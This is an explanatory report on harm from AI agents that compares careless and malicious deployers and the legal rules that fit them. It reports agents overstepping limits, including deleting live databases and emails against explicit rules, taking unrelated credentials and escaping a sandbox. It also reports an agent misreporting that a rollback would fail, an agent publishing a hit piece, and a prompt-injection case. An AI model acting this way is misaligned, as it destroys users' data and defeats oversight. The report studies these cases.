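# Negligent and malicious deployers of AI agents: where the harm comes from and which legal rules fit

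## What counts as careless and what counts as malicious deployment

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a tool, uses it and acts on the result until it completes the task or something stops it. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent built on the same model can run commands on a computer, send mail from somebody's account or spend money. Many of the people who now run agents are not programmers. Some agents have wiped files and broken into another company's systems when nobody wanted them to, and some people have deliberately used agents to commit crimes.

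This has led to a factual dispute over whether careless deployment does more damage than deliberate misuse. It has also led to a legal dispute over which rules would make careless people take more care, and who should pay when they don't. Both depend on who did what to start the agent, and what they knew at the time.

### Developers, deployers and users

The OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023) names three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product around it, writes its standing instructions and connects it to tools. The user starts a session and sets its goal.

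For questions of fault, the most important party is often the person or organisation that sets a particular agent running and gives it a task, access and permissions. From here on, this report calls that party the "deployer". (In the white paper's terms, this is usually the user and sometimes the system deployer.) "Developer" covers both the firm that trains the model and the firm that builds the agent product. "User" means someone who only makes requests of an agent that somebody else set up, such as a customer writing to an airline's support agent.

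One party can fill several of these roles. A programmer who writes a mail-sorting agent and runs it on her own inbox fills all three. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger case: an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was both developer and deployer. Responsibility can also shift between roles depending on the setting. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes medical diagnoses. In a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it, while in a consumer app, more may fall on the company that built the app.

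### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It lost its main database on Friday 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which its founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

PocketOS had given a routine job to Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. The agent was working in a staging environment, which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes as a test version of the software where developers can try changes before customers see them. Partway through, the agent hit a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to clear the error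 by deleting a volume, in effect a virtual disk, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses to prove to another program that it may act. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and he says he didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single command with the token, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database, meaning the live one that customers depended on, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

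Crane could restore only a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning customers came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. He spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, confirms the sequence of events and adds that Crane posted on Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and recovered the data within 30 minutes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, therefore overstates the lasting damage when it refers to "significant data loss".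 The actual harm was a weekend of disruption and emergency manual work, much of which fell on small businesses that had no part in deploying the agent.

Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied with a list of the safety rules it had broken. Headlines called the reply a confession. As Live Science points out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, so the reply is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model. The command log is much better evidence of what happened.

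### Who could have prevented it

Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how several parties can share the blame for an agent's mistake. A user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the system deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. The same problem arose in the PocketOS case, which involved real customers.

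Crane, the founder, had assigned the agent a task in the staging environment, paid for the strongest model on offer and put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. But the agent could read a file containing a token with full powers, and Crane had no recent copy of the database outside Railway, although Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, the narrowest limited to a single environment within a project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

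The two accounts contradict each other on whether tokens can be limited to one environment. Crane seems to be right that they can't be limited to particular operations, because the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list restrict only where a token works. Only a separate login route, meant for third-party apps, offers finer permissions. This matters because, if the domains in question belonged to the live service, a token limited to the production environment might still have deleted the database.

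Cursor's makers could have built the product to ask a human before running any command that destroys data. According to Crane, their documentation advertised guardrails of roughly this kind. The rule that the agent quoted to him covered destructive commands in git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, but not deletion requests to a cloud host. The rule was also only text that the model was supposed to follow, and nothing in the software blocked the request.

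Anthropic knew of the tendency. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that the model was at times "overly agentic", taking risky actions without first seeking permission. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal trials, which closely resembles what happened at PocketOS two months later. Anthropic judged that none of these issues reached a concerning level. Its later work suggests that it could have reduced the tendency further through training before release. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, gives destructive rates of 40–48% for Opus 4.6 in one test and 18–25% for the newer Mythos Preview. That test starts the model from text already written for it, so the rates are weak evidence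 about ordinary use. The published warning also counts against Crane, since a deployer could have read it.

Railway probably had the easiest fix. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so customers could recover them, but its API, which programs use, deleted them immediately. A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for the API. The precaution was probably not burdensome, since Railway already had it in the dashboard and could extend it to the API within days.

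*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats incidents as chains of causes and lists excessive tool access, meaning more tools or privileges than the task needs, among those causes. The PocketOS agent had excessive access. Brinsa, a consultant, observes in the essay *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that the agent broke its written rules but never went beyond the access people had given it.

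### Tort law and the scale of fault

Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel. If no contract between the parties settles a dispute like his, it falls under tort law, the part of civil law that lets people who have been harmed sue whoever is responsible. Damages compensate the victim and give others a reason to take care. Victims bring tort claims themselves, whereas the state prosecutes crimes. Most tort claims involve no allegation that anyone intended harm.

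Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, mainly because otherwise nobody has a reason to prevent it. They were writing for a developer, and they make no strong recommendation about which party this should be, but they rule out the agent itself because it owns nothing and cannot pay. US regulators lean the same way. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". His remark expresses an attitude, and no rule or court decision backs it yet.

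Fault belongs to people and organisations, and lawyers grade it by degree. For example, they might have to grade the fault of a deployer who leaves an access token with full permissions in a folder that an agent can read, if the agent then uses the token to wipe another firm's database.

- It is a pure accident if the deployer did not know what the token could do and a reasonable person in the same position would not have found out either.
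- It is negligence if the deployer did not know, or gave it no thought, but a reasonable person would have checked the token or moved it.
- It is recklessness if the deployer knew that the agent might well delete live data with it, could have moved it in a minute, and left it there anyway.
- It is intent if the deployer wanted the database gone and left the token out for that purpose.

The command and the loss are identical in all four cases, but the cases differ in how much the deployer knew, how large the risk was and how easily the deployer could have removed it. Each of these is a matter of degree. A deployer can half-suspect, for example, that a token is too powerful. Intent is also less clear-cut than it looks, because American tort law also treats a result as intended if the person knew it was substantially certain to follow. Someone who sends an agent to collect prices from a small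 website, knowing that the traffic will knock the site offline, has legally intended the outage even if he only wanted the prices.

A case from November 2026 is hard to place on the scale between carelessness and malice. Waqas (2026) reports in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* that an engineer at Railway, the host in the PocketOS case, admitted testing AI agents on a competitor, Primcloud. Primcloud's founder says the agents looked for customer secrets and scanned its network. No data was lost. The engineer plainly started the test deliberately, but whether he intended the intrusion or disregarded an obvious risk of it depends on what he told the agents to do and what he expected to happen.

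Where a deployer falls on the scale can affect both damages and insurance. Many American states allow punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for recklessness or worse but not for ordinary negligence, and liability insurance usually excludes harm that the policyholder intended. The same conduct can also become more blameworthy as its risks become better known. Crane could say in April that he had not known what his token could do. His post then drew more than 6.8 million views, so a software founder who leaves a similar token unsecured today will find it harder to claim ignorance.

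### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Chocron and colleagues divide harmful agents by the intent of the operator, their word for the deployer. Harm is intentional if the operator deployed the agent to cause it and unintentional otherwise. This division suits their purpose of tracing an agent back to an account, since only a malicious operator will try to evade tracing. They say that it does not settle who bears responsibility. It is too coarse for liability because the unintentional group includes three quite different kinds of deployer.

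The intentional group is the simple one because its members deploy agents in order to cause harm. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used AI tools to compromise several Mexican government bodies.

A careless deployer has a legitimate goal but skips a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a hypothetical case in which a badly configured price-monitoring agent swamps another company's servers with requests. The deployer meant no harm, but a sensible limit on requests would have prevented the overload.

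A deployer can take all reasonable care and still cause harm. In a possible example from September 2026, Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, it had been explicitly instructed to modify only a test copy. A directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another, led the agent out of the copy and into the real files. Opinions differ on whether this was bad luck, and the Reddit commenters cited by Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, blamed the deployer.

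When an outsider hijacks an agent, the attacker intends the harm and the deployer does not. Ezell and colleagues describe a case of this technique, called prompt injection, in which security testers hid instructions in an email that Microsoft 365 Copilot then read. This let them extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The testers were demonstrating a weakness and no harm resulted, but a criminal could do the same. The deployer of a hijacked agent may be blameless, or may have carelessly made a malicious attack far worse by granting access that the task never needed.

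An incident with no attacker may therefore come from a careless deployer, an unlucky one, a badly designed product or several of these together, and the size of the loss does not show which. Cross also reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber some pages. He recovered the files only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them. Without those versions he would have lost a year's work, but he would have been no more careless. The PocketOS incident also had no attacker, and it is still arguable whether Crane, who had written safety rules but did not know what his token could do, fell below the standard of a reasonable founder. Anyone who counts every incident without an attacker as a careless deployment assumes that each deployer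 fell below that standard, and also misses careless deployers whose agents were attacked.

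## The case that careless deployers cause most of the harm

Some people who study or write about AI agents think that most of the harm comes from honest people who set them up badly. They point out that far more people run agents for ordinary work than for crime. Many of those agents can reach files, accounts and money, and keep working unsupervised, so a small mistake in the set-up can destroy something valuable.

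Brinsa argues that an agent's power comes entirely from access that people and organisations supply, and that "autonomy is itself an engineered condition". In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) tells companies that the deployer chooses the agent's tasks, the systems and credentials it can reach, and who watches it. He writes that none of this is in the developer's code. The best research support comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026). They found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents they collected that had caused harm outside a test. They write that in those 62, the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. They don't say how many of the deployers were at fault.

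The argument from numbers also depends on the size of the losses. Suppose a million people run agents and 100 of them are malicious. If the honest ones cause an average of $50 of damage a year, mostly through a few bad accidents, their total is about $50 million. The malicious ones would have to cause an average of about $500,000 each to match it. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good count of malicious deployers. Whatever the real figures are, honest deployers do more total harm only if the ratio of honest to malicious deployers is greater than the ratio of the average malicious deployer's damage to the average honest one's.

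OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that people install on their own computers to connect a language model to their messages, files and calendar. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents of Chaos* that on a personal machine it can by default reach every local file, credential and service. It also runs automatically every 30 minutes to check for tasks. They ran their own agents on separate virtual machines to avoid exposing personal data.

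The study gives less support to the idea that agents act unattended. Over two weeks in early 2026, people started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even after being told to work alone. Agents have improved since then, but the study shows that agents with wide access don't always act independently.

### How ordinary mistakes turn into losses

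News reports usually name a cause for an incident without testing it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blamed and one without it, and gave the same job to agents built on five current models. The agents caused the reported harm in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The hazards greatly increased the risk of harm in these tests, and a deployer can often remove them. But the tests can't prove what happened in the original incidents, because the rebuilt versions fill gaps in the public reports with neutral defaults.

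**Excessive or leftover permissions.** In December 2025 a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to examine their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blamed user error, saying that Kiro normally requests authorisation but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the engineer rather than the product. But Amazon was also the deployer, and by its own account it had given the engineer too much access.

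A deployer can also grant access without noticing, by leaving a browser signed in. Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. The government began an investigation in September 2026 as a result. When Wang and colleagues recreated the incident, agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions.

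One careless practice is letting an agent do test work with access to live data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin later recovered the data.

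The agent's development work and the live app used the same database. Wang and colleagues built a version in which an agent had to fix a broken search page, and the project's tests recreated a table in the live database. Running the tests to check the repair therefore wiped the 1,206 invented records that stood in for the live data. Current models wiped the records in about half the sessions. All 15 control sessions, in which the tests used a temporary database, kept the records.

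It's harder to say that Lemkin was the careless one. The Stack suggests he hadn't read the manual, and doubts that a quickly built pet project deserved to be called "production". But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit then began separating development and live databases automatically. Someone who buys a product because it handles the technical side may reasonably expect that separation from the start.

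**No confirmation before irreversible actions.** Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS, and he wanted the two sites to share infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude advised against sharing, but Grigorev went ahead with it.

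Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description. The agent ran Terraform's destroy command, and Grigorev let it run. The command deleted the network, the services and a database holding two and a half years of course records, along with the snapshots meant for recovery. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev got the database back, as he explains in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Terraform can list everything it is about to delete, so a careful look at that list would probably have prevented the loss.

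Wang and colleagues tested user confirmation as a defence and found that it eliminated the harm for all five models. Their result probably overstates how well confirmation would work in real offices, because the user was simulated and approved only actions that the task had asked for. A person who has already approved dozens of requests that morning may well approve the next one without reading it.

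One agent in Wang and colleagues' collection, which had no spending cap, transferred about $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet because a token amount was in the wrong unit. A limit on single transfers would have stopped the payment despite the error. In a reconstruction of the incident, none of the five current models repeated the mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, did. Better models may therefore make some of these accidents rarer, but a deployer who sets a cap doesn't have to rely on that.

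In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 of its user's emails, although she had told it only to suggest deletions. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw shortens the record of a long session by summarising it. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent then carried on cleaning the inbox without that limit.

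An instruction typed into a chat is only text, like the written rules at PocketOS, and it can also disappear. If the agent had been allowed only to read and label mail, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

Without independent logs, a deployer may have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. After the deletion at Replit, Lemkin asked the agent whether he could restore the database, and it told him the rollback function wouldn't work. He later found that it did, and The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the function. Lemkin told Fortune he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it. A log kept outside the agent's control can't prevent the first deletion, but it lets the deployer see what the agent did and begin repairs sooner.

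Judging fault also requires public records. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders still can't say with confidence how much of the loss came from his instructions, Replit's design or the model.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Agents can also hurt people who never agreed to deal with them. Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for contributions and had set that task aside for newcomers.

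The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the episode in his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. No money or data was lost, but a volunteer had to defend his reputation against a text that an agent could produce in minutes and that anyone searching for his name might find.

For several days nobody knew whose agent it was. Then someone claiming to be the operator came forward anonymously and described the project as an experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. This person said they had supervised the agent very little, had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up. The operator had given the agent a personality file that encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down.

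If the operator's account is true, this is a nearly pure case of careless deployment. The operator let an agent with a combative personality publish publicly online under its own name, and checked on it only occasionally. But the operator is anonymous and has an obvious interest in denying intent, and outsiders can't verify the account. An operator who had told the agent to write the attack could have given the same explanation.

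### What scans reveal about non-expert deployers

Individual stories can't show how common bad set-ups are. Security researchers have tried to measure this by scanning the internet for them.

Censys, a company that maps devices connected to the internet, found 21,639 publicly reachable OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, a few days after the program became popular. Most people who run a personal assistant don't need to put its control panel on the public internet, so the count is good evidence that many people skipped a precaution. However, it includes installations that ask for a password or token, and it doesn't show whether the owners had technical expertise.

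"Vibe coding" lets non-programmers build an app by describing it in ordinary language to an agent, usually without reading the code it writes. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable, a vibe-coding product. In 170 of them, about 10%, outsiders could read data that the app should have protected, such as names, email addresses and the secret keys of other services. Replit competed with Lovable, which is a reason for caution, but the method is simple and others could repeat the scan.

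The most striking case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Its founder had announced that he hadn't written a line of its code. Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found that they could read and change its database, which held around 1.5 million tokens. Each token would have let a stranger take over an agent's account. Wiz reported the flaw and Moltbook fixed it.

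These scans measure weaknesses, and most weaknesses never lead to a loss. They also mix badly deployed agents, such as exposed OpenClaw panels, with badly built products, such as leaky Lovable apps, which an agent helped to write but which may not contain one. Nobody seems to have measured how often non-experts' agents cause actual harm compared with professionals' agents. The scans support the more modest conclusion that many people now run software whose basic safety they can't check.

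SaaStr, Lemkin's own community, drew a similar lesson. It reports that he built more than ten working apps without writing traditional code, and that people have used them over 750,000 times. Yet after the deletion, it told founders without technical training that they would still have to learn "some actual software development practices". Agents let people launch a product before learning those practices. A vibe coder may first hear about test databases and backups after the data is gone, whereas programmers normally hear about them long before they are given a live system with customers.

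### Professionals made several of these mistakes too

Experienced people were involved in several of the cases above, which suggests that the trouble doesn't come mainly from amateurs. Grigorev teaches Terraform, the program that erased his database, and he told the interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that this made the story a bit embarrassing. The AWS engineer worked for the world's largest cloud provider. Summer Yue, whose emails OpenClaw deleted, led work on AI alignment at Meta, and she called the incident a rookie mistake. Even the companies that train the models have had accidents with their own agents.

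Expertise doesn't prevent careless deployment, and in some ways it may encourage it, because skilled people have more powerful credentials and more confidence. Grigorev said that he knew Terraform well enough to feel comfortable. Yue trusted her agent with her real inbox because it had behaved well on a smaller practice one.

All this is compatible with the careless-deployer view, which is about people who skip precautions. Professionals can skip them as easily as anybody else. The view doesn't support the stronger claim that non-experts cause most of the damage, and the known cases are a poor sample for settling that question. Grigorev and Yue understood what had gone wrong and published it to large audiences. A shop owner whose agent quietly deleted half her customer list would be less likely to do that, and might not even realise that the agent was responsible.

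Professionals do seem to have an advantage after an accident. Grigorev could identify the command that did the damage and restrict what his agent could access. He takes responsibility for the accident. Rootly's account of his fixes puts limits on access ahead of attempts to block every dangerous command. A non-expert often needs someone else to build those limits into the product.

A more serious difficulty is that a model that noticed the hazards would have avoided many of the same losses. Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool output that named the danger and its consequence, for example that the tests would erase the live database. Harm fell for all five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell to 2%. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83–98%. The agents could evidently act on the danger once a warning pointed it out, but had mostly failed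 to spot it on their own. This is a weak reason to ask deployers for better warnings, because a deployer who knew exactly which warning to write would usually have removed the hazard already.

### Ferguson's remarks on who answers for agents

Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, partly supports the careless-deployer view. At a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026, he objected to anthropomorphizing AI tools. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said in remarks quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" with wills of their own. He added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, the audit trails later showed those systems carrying out instructions.

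Ferguson was mainly talking about AI companies. As Hennis acknowledges, Reuters understood Ferguson to mean developers who instruct agents, and within days news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Hennis argues that the same reasoning applies to any organisation whose staff instruct an agent. This is a reasonable extension, but it comes from Hennis rather than the FTC.

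Ferguson's record makes the extension more plausible. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. By Brinsa's summary, he would hold the provider of a general-purpose tool responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. That leaves more responsibility with whoever uses the tool, at least in cases of deception. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

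But his remark about instructions doesn't fit several of the cases in this section. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing, and Yue had told hers only to suggest deletions. Both agents disobeyed. PocketOS's agent also broke written rules, and Brinsa concludes from that case that an agent's access usually determines how much damage it can do. For accidents like these, it makes more sense to ask what the deployer let the agent access than what the deployer told it to do.

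The requirement of intent creates another gap in the law. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee the following week that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers only people who access a computer intentionally, so it may not apply to a deployer whose badly configured agent enters someone else's system, however careless the configuration was.

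## The case that deliberate misuse is the larger danger

Someone who thinks criminals are the larger danger can accept that accidents with agents are far more common, because the disagreement is about how much damage each group does. In the earlier invented example, each malicious deployer had to cause about $500,000 of damage a year for the totals to match, which isn't much for a competent extortionist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, though it doesn't report that anyone paid.

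The view also rests on rare events, such as a biological attack, that could outweigh many years of deleted databases.

### How an attack differs from an accident

Deliberate misuse can do more harm than an accident because a thief seeks out whatever is worth most, rather than damaging whatever the agent happens to reach. Anthropic tracked several people it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to increase the pressure. They also got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

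Accidents are often easier to undo than deliberate attacks. Lemkin and Baude got their data back because an earlier version survived. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations in spring 2026 tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring them would have reinfected the system. Backups also don't help against theft, because the thief still has the data.

Attackers also adapt to defences. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. A safeguard that prevents most accidents may therefore fail to stop an attacker. Suppose there are ten ways to lose a database and a safeguard blocks nine of them. If accidents are spread evenly across the ten, the safeguard prevents about 90% of accidents, but an attacker with time to try all ten will still find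 the one that works.

A criminal who finds a method that works has reason to use it again. The extortionist with the 26 gigabytes later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one method with small changes. Accidents also recur, because many people start from the same default settings, but most people change something after an accident, as Grigorev did.

Criminals also hide. Chocron and colleagues point out that the victim of an agent sees its traffic, while the AI company holds the logs that identify the account, and neither can easily match the two. They propose planting a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it and asking the company to search its logs for that phrase. An honest deployer's agent will normally pass the phrase to the model unchanged, but a malicious deployer can rewrite everything the agent reads before the model receives it. For those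 cases, Chocron and colleagues designed subtler markers based on the meaning of the text.

### What AI companies have caught people doing

AI companies publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024, including scammers, propagandists and hackers. It found that they "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and gained no new means of attack from its models. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware in live operations that used AI to change its behaviour while running. Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code espionage campaign in the same month.

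In 2026 agents did most of the work in some attacks. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The intruders then took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, agents did nearly all of this. The activist who attacked political organisations seems to have worked alone, yet went after 42 targets and broke into at least 14. In one case the activist stole about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions.

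SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a similar case that Google's investigators found. A criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own technical problems as they went.

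The largest count comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account on how threatening the person was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

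About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but that figure isn't the share of attacks that agents carried out. Most of the account holders used an agent much as an honest programmer does, to write code that they would run themselves. About 560 of the 832 wanted help developing malware, and only 54 used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network, the kind of live work that went with the highest risk scores.

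These sources are good evidence that criminals and states now use agents seriously, but poor evidence about total harm. Anthropic selects its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to classify. Each company mainly sees misuse of its own models, and none of them adds up victims' losses in money.

It's also hard to know how much of the harm would have happened anyway. ShinyHunters was stealing data before it had agents, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. Anthropic found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique, and in several of the most serious ones a human directed every step. It argues that agents mainly reduce the labour and skill that an attack needs, which makes more victims worth attacking.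 (The same doubt applies to accidents, since engineers deleted live databases by mistake long before agents existed.)

### Fraud totals mix agents with deepfakes

The best official loss figure comes from the FBI, whose complaint centre first counted AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, people filed 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost across all complaints. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

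iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* adds that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, and that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. A victim may never learn that a scammer used AI.

But the $893 million covers any scheme in which the complaint referred to AI, whether or not an agent was involved. The reference might be to a cloned voice, a faked video or a well-written email. Victims can sometimes recognise a fake video, but they would rarely know whether a person or an agent had sent the messages around it. These figures therefore don't show whether agents account for most of the losses or hardly any.

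Other totals have the same problem. MIT's tracker classes about half of its reported AI incidents as intentional, but MIT also lists the most common purpose of the systems involved as making deepfake videos, which doesn't require an agent. The two propaganda networks described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) didn't require one either. They used ChatGPT to produce comments and images for social media, and most of their posts got little or no visible response.

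Some fraud uses AI systems that may not count as agents. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins once they used up their message quota. The operator had instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, and its software tracked which users were becoming suspicious. The personas ran without supervision, as agents do, but they mainly wrote messages and had little need to choose tools. Anthropic does not say how much the users lost.

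### The argument from the worst case

Suppose malicious use of AI adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss (probability times damage) is $1 billion a year, twenty times the $50 million that honest deployers caused in the earlier example. If the added chance is only one in a million, the expected loss falls to $1 million a year and ordinary accidents matter more. So the argument depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

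Biology is the usual example. Anthropic is confident that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, so it has put stronger restrictions on the most recent ones.

Anthropic also describes five cases of worrying biological research on its platform. In May 2026 its filters blocked a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. The people in all five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. The cases are evidence that people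 hide their identities to get AI help with dangerous research, but not that anyone has used AI to make a biological weapon.

There is at least one sign that criminals have prepared for large-scale cyberattacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped them find and exploit the flaw, but the report doesn't establish that the model was working as an agent. The flaw let them bypass the second step of a login, though they still needed valid passwords. Google alerted the makers and may have prevented the attack.

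The claim that the worst events need intent is open to doubt. Anthropic warns that the bird flu research could lead to a serious laboratory accident. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had no malicious deployer. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. They designed their risk score to register such a case even though the user intended no harm. A very damaging cyber incident might not require the long series of intentional steps that a deliberate biological attack probably does.

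### Why tools aimed at intent miss careless people

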